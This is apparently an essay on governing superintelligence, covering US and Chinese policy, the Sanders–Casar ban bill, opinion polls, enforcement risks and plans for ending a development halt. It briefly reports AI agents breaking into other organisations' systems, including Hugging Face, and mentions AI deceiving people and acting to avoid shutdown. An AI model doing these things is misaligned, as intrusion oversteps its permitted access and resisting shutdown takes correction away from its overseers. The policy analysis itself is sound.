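The US government has forced companies to restrict powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, export controls had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found it had similar capabilities. These measures controlled who could use a finished model but didn't stop either company from training a stronger one.

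The Trump administration prefers new safety rules to be voluntary. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force. Because it concerns how companies manage their AI, a company could comply fully while building superintelligence as fast as possible.

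An executive order rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models, although it includes some national security measures. Trump also opposes international rules. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management.

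"SI" stands for superintelligence, but Trump and his officials use the word for AI in general. An agreement on "super intelligence" announced by the White House may therefore concern existing chatbots or military software.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

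The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans on 10 November, shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology. These exchanges could help both governments recognise a dangerous model, but would not stop either from building one.

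At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterwards that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement is the closest the two leaders have come to a shared prohibition, but it restricts only how armies use AI and doesn't stop laboratories from making it more capable. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved one made by a machine.

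BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a much broader agreement on AI safety than Bessent described. Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* saw few concrete results for the United States. On the day of the meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

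Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Japan and South Korea signed, but Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* does not list the Netherlands or Taiwan, which have the most important chokepoints in chip production, among the signatories. These partnerships could one day help enforce a ban, but for now they are meant to secure the members' own supplies.

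On 23 September, technology executives also urged the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The appeal is not binding, and either great power could veto a binding resolution.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Of these proposals, the Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a binding ban. Introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Castro opposed the bill, arguing that China would keep going.

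According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would also stop companies from training or modifying systems that use at least 10²⁵ operations, or deploying unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A president who disliked this pause could end it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules.

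The department's head would adjust the threshold every year. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft, within two years to cover the same capabilities.

The bill calls for international agreements to deal with projects abroad (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*), but a president would have to be willing to negotiate them.

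Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". But Cappelletti also writes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the bill was still in committee in November.

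Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. If so, it will be easier to get the bill a hearing, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

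| Step | Who has to comply | Who checks | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody | Nobody | Capability, if governments adopted it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing yet |
| Company pauses | Each company, by choice | The company itself | Capability, for a few weeks |
| US restrictions on released models | Anthropic and OpenAI | The American government | Who can use capable models |
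| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors and board committees | How companies manage AI |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments, without legal force | No inspections announced | Management and military use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers under American law, if it passes | A new federal department | Capability |

The dialogue, which includes both great powers, has no definition, inspectorate or penalties. The bill has all three, but it isn't law and covers only one country.

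### Is the political will absent?

Governments are willing to interfere with the AI industry when they think a rival might benefit from its technology. American officials have used legal force to make two leading companies restrict their models and to repeatedly cut China's access to chips. They acted partly because of what the models could do. The American government hasn't shown that it would accept limits on its own country's progress in return for limits on China's.

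China's position is harder to judge. Xi's support for human control is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but also with building it and trying to control it. The United States has not tested his position by offering to stop pursuing superintelligence.

Companies have responded to the incidents more than governments have. OpenAI paused its most capable models, and the heads of several rival companies now say they want to slow down. The clearest government response is the US–China channel for reporting serious incidents, agreed two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The channel may help in the next emergency, but it doesn't make one less likely. The new chip restrictions were probably a response to an earlier scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China.

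Five months is a short time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, and the break-ins were far less serious than a loss of control. Governments might react much more strongly to an incident that killed people, though by then it might be too late.

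## Public opinion on banning superintelligence

Most Americans tell pollsters they want superintelligence delayed or banned. The size of that majority depends on how the question is worded and, even more, on which other answers people can choose.

### Where the 64% figure comes from

The best-known result comes from a survey by the consultancy Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, which published it in the same month as its Statement on Superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They read a description of "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence, and said whether and how they thought companies should develop it.

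The 64% combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% thought developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The total therefore fits a ban that can be lifted once a condition is met, like the one in the Statement. Only 30% chose a permanent ban, as the Sanders–Casar bill proposes.

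Just 5% of Americans surveyed wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, presented this in an institute press release as "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes people with no clear opinion and the roughly 11% who would let companies build it through normal business processes.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that Roussel and colleagues say corroborated the 64% measured a different opinion. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) describes an online poll of 4,415 adults from May 2023, more than two years before the poll that found 64%. In it, 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Reuters mentions no question about a ban. Someone can think AI is dangerous and still want companies to build it, as the heads of several AI companies do.

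### What happens when people have another option

Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative in a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards, a milder form of regulation, by 66% to 21%.

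In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The two results are compatible because the standards on offer included measures to stop AI from evading human control, so a voter who expected them to work had no need for a ban. The ban would also have stopped models well short of superintelligence, as the MIRI draft would. Voters seem to support the aim of the prevention target much more strongly than the strictest way of reaching it.

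Later polls fit this pattern. In a September 2026 poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone. CBS News summarised its own poll that month as finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters in a Bryson Gillette study opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

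An older YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute had a similar result, with 63% of respondents wanting regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. A Eurobarometer survey published that February found that 84% of people in the European Union thought AI at work needed careful management. That question was about privacy and openness in the workplace, so the result is weak evidence of Europeans' views on superintelligence.

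| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Reuters | May 2023, 4,415 US adults | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agree, 22% disagree |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, in PC Gamer | September 2023, 1,118 US voters | Regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% in favour |
| YouGov for ControlAI | January 2025, 2,344 British adults | Outlawing smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |
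| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed controllable and safe |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 US likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
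| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026, over 1,300 US likely voters | Temporary pause plus permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

### Sponsors, conditions and knowledge

Groups that want strict rules paid for most of the polls that mention a ban. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* (2026) that its purpose includes educating people about "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence", and it has a sister organisation that does advocacy. A sponsor can influence results without falsifying anything, by choosing the definitions and the alternatives offered. News organisations and academic pollsters have less reason to do this, and they also find widespread worry, though they usually ask about AI in general.

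The phrase "until it is safe" makes a proposal easy to accept, because few people would ask for an unsafe superintelligence. Someone who expects developers to prove safety next year can give the same answer as someone who thinks they never will.

Many respondents also know little about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 53% of adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it in March 2026, compared with 51% a year earlier.

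The Future of Life Institute emphasises that better-informed people are more cautious. In its survey, 72% of those who scored highest on a test of AI knowledge wanted superhuman AI delayed or forbidden, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the test asked what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving people and acting to avoid shutdown. A high score therefore partly measures whether someone believes alarming claims about AI, even if those claims are true.

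By contrast, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. When people can agree with contradictory policies, high support for one doesn't show that they would choose it.

### Lost benefits, China and inspections

Most respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey wanted to delay superhuman AI, even though most also saw good reasons to develop it. Two-thirds considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason, and 59% said the same of competing with other countries. Sixty-six percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it.

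A voter who supports a ban in a survey hasn't had to give up a better medical tool, a job at a data centre or part of a pension invested in AI companies. Pollsters could set a harder test by explaining which new models the MIRI draft would forbid and asking respondents whether they would accept ten years without them.

Americans seem to care more about controlling AI than about beating China. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so these ratings don't show whether people who care more about control would support an American ban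 if China kept going.

Arguments about innovation don't necessarily change people's minds about regulation. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that people were receptive to the claim that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI. They also favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

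The Fulcrum reports 77% support for letting the government audit AI programs already in use, with 74% support among Republicans. This is encouraging for domestic inspections. The MIRI draft would go further by letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which voters might find far harder to accept.

### Is opinion changing?

Asking the same question repeatedly is a better way to track opinion than comparing different polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, from February–March and June–July 2026. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. The Center also reported that opposition to a data centre near home rose by 12 points to 61%.

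Over a longer period, Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%. Neither the Gallup nor the Annenberg surveys measured support for banning superintelligence, and the Annenberg surveys ended before most of the disclosures about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems.

Two polls found that nearly the same share of Americans think AI is moving too quickly, but they don't establish that opinion stayed the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, and the October survey by the Associated Press and NORC reports 64%. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, whereas nearly everyone in the October survey picked a speed. Among Pew's respondents who picked one, about 75% thought AI was moving too quickly.

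### From opinion to votes

A politician needs to know how many people would change their vote over a ban, and polls of support for a ban don't measure this. Suppose 68% of voters support it and 25% oppose it, but only 3% of supporters and 10% of opponents would switch candidates over it. A candidate who backed the ban would then gain about 2.0% of voters and lose 2.5%. These switching rates are invented to illustrate how a candidate can lose votes on balance by backing a popular policy.

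Superintelligence isn't the AI danger that worries people most. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third of the country is a lot of people, but worry about jobs gives politicians a reason to protect workers, which they can do without banning superintelligence.

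Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that leading Democrats were avoiding a proposed pause on AI, while midterm candidates in both parties were quicker to support limits on data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new ones. Voters can see and hear data centres and blame them for their electricity bills. Stopping new data centres would slow the growth of computing in the United States, but companies could build elsewhere and keep using the sites they have.

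Support for restraint may also be growing more partisan. In 2023, Reuters found that 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI could threaten humankind. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differ, so wording may explain part of the reversal. But voters often follow their party's leaders on subjects they know little about, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while the best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from the left.

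A wider party gap would make a treaty much harder to ratify, because ratification requires the votes of two-thirds of senators. Many Republicans still support regulation, though. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 61% of Republican likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, compared with 82% of Democrats.

The AI industry can make supporting a ban politically riskier. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. But AI companies disagree about regulation, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

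Such money can work without changing anyone's opinion of AI. In 2024 a cryptocurrency fund spent about $10 million on advertisements attacking Katie Porter, a candidate in California's Senate primary, on subjects other than cryptocurrency. The money may not have caused her loss, but other politicians could still conclude that opposing the industry was risky. This tactic works best when few people base their vote on the issue, and it would be less effective if an AI disaster made AI the main subject of an election.

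### The nuclear test ban

Public pressure has helped produce an international restriction before. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis later collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the tests spread into milk.

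In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Public fear was only one cause. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and both wanted to make it harder for other countries to build bombs.

The treaty removed most of the fallout that had alarmed people, but it allowed underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it, and France and China refused to sign. Public pressure on AI could similarly lead to rules about data centres and jobs while laboratories keep working towards superintelligence. AI campaigners may also have less time than the nine years that passed between the fishing boat incident and the treaty.

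### Countries without competitive elections

Chinese citizens can't vote out a government that builds superintelligence, and they may be less inclined than Americans to restrain AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. However, the Chinese sample came from the online population, which tends to be richer and more urban than the country as a whole. People can also like AI products and still oppose superintelligence.

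Public anger can still influence the Chinese government. After protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, the government lifted most of them within weeks, though the virus was already spreading and the restrictions were expensive. The restrictions affected daily life across the country, whereas a secret AI project might affect nobody until it was too late. Organising against it would also be difficult. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors allowed much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

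Scientists with access to leaders may have more influence than the public. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume nuclear testing, but failed. By his own account, he suggested a partial test ban to a senior official the following year. A Chinese AI researcher who feared loss of control could also appeal to leaders, but would have to persuade a few officials who face no pressure from an electorate.

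Public support could also help after a treaty takes effect, because employees who believe in a ban are more likely to report a secret project. If their own government runs the project, they would need a safe way to reach foreign inspectors.

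## Dangers of the enforcement system and how it would end

Governments could abuse the powers they would need to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, they would know where nearly every AI chip was, approve or refuse training runs, interview researchers and punish anyone who published forbidden methods. A president could use enforcement as a pretext to close a data centre that served the opposition or investigate a scientist who had criticised him. Governments have abused security powers before. In 1963 the American attorney general approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King because one of King's advisers was suspected of communist ties, and the FBI used its surveillance of King to try to discredit him.

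The system would also favour the United States and China, which would run it at first. A country that rents its computing abroad could lose access through a decision it had no vote on. The treaty would give China, a one-party state that already censors its citizens, a say over computing everywhere.

### Bostrom's argument for more policing

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for accepting such dangers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

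Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on physics research would fail, because somebody would leak the secret or work it out again. Police could seize batteries and glass, but never all of them. If one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, the world has about 8,000 such people. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the worst technologies would need only one user.

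Bostrom concludes that a civilisation facing such inventions needs two abilities it now lacks. Each state must be capable of preventive policing, meaning that it can stop almost anyone on its territory from committing a highly illegal act. The world must also have a reliable way to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states. He hypothesises that without these abilities, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

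Bostrom describes an extreme form of policing called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. It would take many years to build, but a disaster might come with only hours or days of warning, so he considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused.

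Bostrom takes no overall position on whether people should build such a system. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. If a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because no other state could try an alternative. Even while unused, the system would make oppression more likely.

His argument supports powers to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city or building a machine that will kill everyone. Training a large model doesn't fit that description, because millions of people want better models. The argument does less to justify policing the ordinary research that might lead to superintelligence.

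The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, a general surveillance system would create a lasting danger of tyranny to guard against a catastrophic technology that may not exist. But governments can restrict superintelligence without accepting Bostrom's general hypothesis. They need good evidence only about this one technology, and they can build narrower controls for it.

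### From watching data centres to watching people

Those controls can be much narrower as long as dangerous AI requires a large data centre. An inspector can count chips and measure power there without learning what anyone does at home. Bostrom similarly argues that states need the Panopticon when anyone can use a dangerous technology. If only a few states can use it, he thinks they mainly need a way to restrain one another, and he is unsure that watching their own citizens would help.

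Enforcement would move towards the Panopticon if compute requirements fell, if someone found a new method that needed few chips, or if a dangerous model that could run on a small cluster leaked. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers and says that doing so would be wrong.

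Even if training costs stay the same, monitoring AI use becomes more intrusive as people rely on AI for more of their lives. This is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal. According to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, inspectors could read AI traffic as plain text through taps on optical cables. Consumer services could run without keeping records on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, less than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026. Another 100 million could run with a partial guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion with none.

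The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would let most commercial and personal AI use qualify for privacy, but only with models behind the frontier. The critic mainly objects that nothing would make governments keep even this promise. A country could lose its chips for secretly training a forbidden model but would face no penalty for reading its citizens' messages. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private and open-weight models stayed legal. If so, negotiators could remove some of the worst surveillance without giving up the agreement.

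### Does racing concentrate power more?

MIRI's researchers concede that a government could abuse their system, but they think racing to build superintelligence is worse. If a company builds one it can control, perhaps one to ten people will command the most powerful technology in history. A halt prevents that and gives governments time to prepare. They suggest limiting abuse through joint control by several states, narrow legal powers and openness.

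The comparison leaves out what happens after the halt. Somebody may still build superintelligence then, and its owner could also become a tyrant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose racing carries a 20% chance of loss of control and, if control holds, a 20% chance of tyranny. The overall chance of tyranny is then 16%. Now suppose a halt carries a 5% chance of producing a tyranny itself and lowers the later chance of loss of control to 5%. If the later chance of tyranny when control holds stays at 20%, the overall chance of tyranny rises to about 23%.

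The halt is still better on these numbers, because the chance of either disaster falls from 36% to 28%. But MIRI's narrower claim about tyranny holds only if people also use the time to distribute control over AI more widely. To bring the overall chance of tyranny below 16%, they would have to cut the later chance from 20% to about 12%. Solving alignment wouldn't do this, because a tyrant would also want an obedient AI.

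Plan A tries to spread control by making nearly all frontier research public at once. Outsiders could rent time on the same machines as company researchers, and no company could keep its methods secret. A commenter on the critique objected that every such plan has a similar version in which the governments running it keep the power for themselves, and that those governments would prefer that version. Publishing research makes abuse easier to see, but the public still needs courts or elections that can stop it.

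### Benefits delayed by five, ten or thirty years

The table extends the earlier calculation about the risks of waiting, using the same yearly risks of 0.75% for an individual's death and 0.1% for a catastrophe unrelated to AI. It shows how far the halt must reduce the risk from building superintelligence to be worthwhile, if building it now carries a 20% risk.

| Length of halt | Deaths from all causes at today's rate | Risk must fall below, counting only people alive now | Risk must fall below, counting civilisation's survival |
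|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 300 million | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| 10 years | 600 million | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| 30 years | 1.8 billion | Not worthwhile even at zero | 17.6% |

A thirty-year halt is too long for people alive now, even if it makes superintelligence perfectly safe. The delay seems to do civilisation little harm, but the enforcers add a danger of their own. If they had a 0.5% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, and that were as bad as losing control of superintelligence, a thirty-year halt would have to cut the AI risk to about 4% to be worthwhile, and a ten-year halt would have to cut it to 15%.

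These figures probably exaggerate what living people would lose, because they assume that superintelligence would end ordinary death immediately. The loss also depends on what the halt allows. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes triple-digit yearly economic growth and cures for cancer by 2035, all before superintelligence. Those forecasts are very optimistic and rely on AI as capable as the best human experts. The MIRI draft aims to stop development before that point, so people would lose far more each year under its halt.

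### Does a halt store up a sudden jump?

Critics worry about a "capability overhang", a gap between the systems developers are allowed to build and the ones they could build. If chips and methods kept improving during a halt, developers could go straight to the most capable systems possible when it ended, without the experience of building the ones in between.

The size of the gap depends on what the halt restricts. Suppose a five-year halt limits only training runs. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve 243-fold. If computing power keeps doubling every nine months, it grows about 100-fold. Together, these gains make the largest possible training run equivalent to one about 25,000 times larger than was possible before the halt. If a treaty also holds the stock of chips level and slows research to a tenth of its usual pace, the increase is only 1.7-fold.

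Governments can release even a large overhang gradually by raising the limit in steps, but the agreement might collapse before they finish. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* expects a complete pause to fall apart within years or decades and the race to resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before the last one expired in 2026. The overhang is therefore a good reason to restrict chips and research as well as training, and not to plan a halt much longer than governments can sustain.

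### Ways to end a halt

MIRI's researchers want the time used to develop a mature science of alignment. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions may include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly calls for "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. MIRI thinks five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. However, the halt would limit researchers to building their record on systems far weaker than superintelligence, so methods that had worked for twenty years could still fail on the first strong system.

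Human enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour, could take much more than a decade. If scientists needed five years to develop a genetic method, and the first people born with the enhancement began research at 25, the halt would have to last thirty years before their work began. A method that worked on adults would be much faster, if scientists could find one.

AI-assisted research could be faster still. MIRI objects that an early system may be too weak to solve alignment and a more capable one too dangerous to use. The system must either have the goal of helping or be unable to do harm while it works, and MIRI doubts that anyone could be confident of either.

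MIRI's possible conditions also include a jointly run project. If the great powers built superintelligence together, none would need to rush for fear that another would get there first, so they could proceed more carefully. But they would still have to know how to control it, and whoever captured the project would have no rival.

Aguirre would keep his ban on systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence even if alignment research went well, because he thinks they would amount to a second species that replaces people. Tool AI could still be very capable as long as it didn't combine all three. He would enforce the ban with caps on the computing used to train and run models, and with strict liability for developers who combine the three properties.

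His ban needn't be permanent. People might later choose to build more independent systems, but only through a deliberate decision by "humanity as a whole". Until then, enforcers would have to stop programmers from letting a general, intelligent tool choose its next action and carry it out. This is a fairly small step that many programmers already take, and it makes the tool much more autonomous. His cap on running models would limit the damage, but it would also require close monitoring of how people use AI.

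### The AI Futures scenario

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines several of these exits. It describes a future in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments behave as they realistically would:

- **2029.** The United States and China agree to regulate AI together. Large-scale research stops for about six months.
- **2030 to 2035.** Both countries move almost all AI chips to sites that the other can inspect. Companies train stronger models under a limit that the two governments raise together.
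- **2035.** Development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
- **2040.** Governments judge the systems fully aligned and give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People still make ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s and most people would live on a public dividend, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

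Hidden chips are the plan's first weakness in meeting the prevention target. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. China has roughly two million H100-equivalents today, so about 30,000 would stay hidden. If a dangerous system takes 50,000 chips for a year, as assumed earlier, a secret project could build one in twenty months. The AI Futures Project calculates that it would take more than a decade. Much of the difference is probably because the shorter estimate assumes that the violator already knows how to build the system.

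Public research would supply some of that knowledge. The transparency plan's very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. The project accepts this because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. Openness has the large advantage that outside scientists could expose a false safety claim, but it also shortens a violator's breakout time.

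Thieves may also be able to copy models out of the guarded data centres. Alexander writes that doing this over the network would take decades. The transparency plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, and at that rate a terabyte takes twelve days. Both claims can be true only if future models are hundreds of times larger, or if a thief could use only a tiny part of the connection without anyone noticing.

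Alexander also explains why the scenario doesn't wait longer. During a longer wait, the agreement might collapse, a secret project might succeed, and the risk of other disasters such as nuclear war would add up. As training got cheaper, governments would eventually have to accept more danger or adopt controls that he calls "authoritarian-seeming". The scenario avoids that choice by giving AI systems powers that people might never be able to take back. If the scenario is wrong about alignment in 2040, the plan leads to the uncontrolled superintelligence it was meant to prevent.

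### Who decides that it is safe?

Under the MIRI draft, either great power could veto the end of the halt. China might refuse to lift it while American companies were ahead, or demand trade concessions in return. A dissatisfied government could also leave the treaty, which would end the halt whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

Plan A leaves such decisions to bargaining. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Each country could destroy the other's AI computing but would lose its own, so a failed negotiation could be extremely damaging. The scenario's author answered that even this would be better than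 today's situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

Any better procedure has to settle who breaks a tie. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other do it, and neither may want to give the deciding vote to other countries. Scientists could judge the evidence, but those at AI companies have a financial interest in resuming, and those at the inspectorate might lose their jobs if that happened. Advanced AI could advise them, but its advice would be least reliable on whether people can trust it.

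Negotiators also have to choose what happens if governments can't agree on whether to extend the halt. If it expires automatically after ten years, the enforcers must justify keeping their powers, but a government that wants to race to superintelligence can refuse to renew it. If it continues automatically, a single government can block its end long after the danger has passed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives privileges to five nuclear-armed states, took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.
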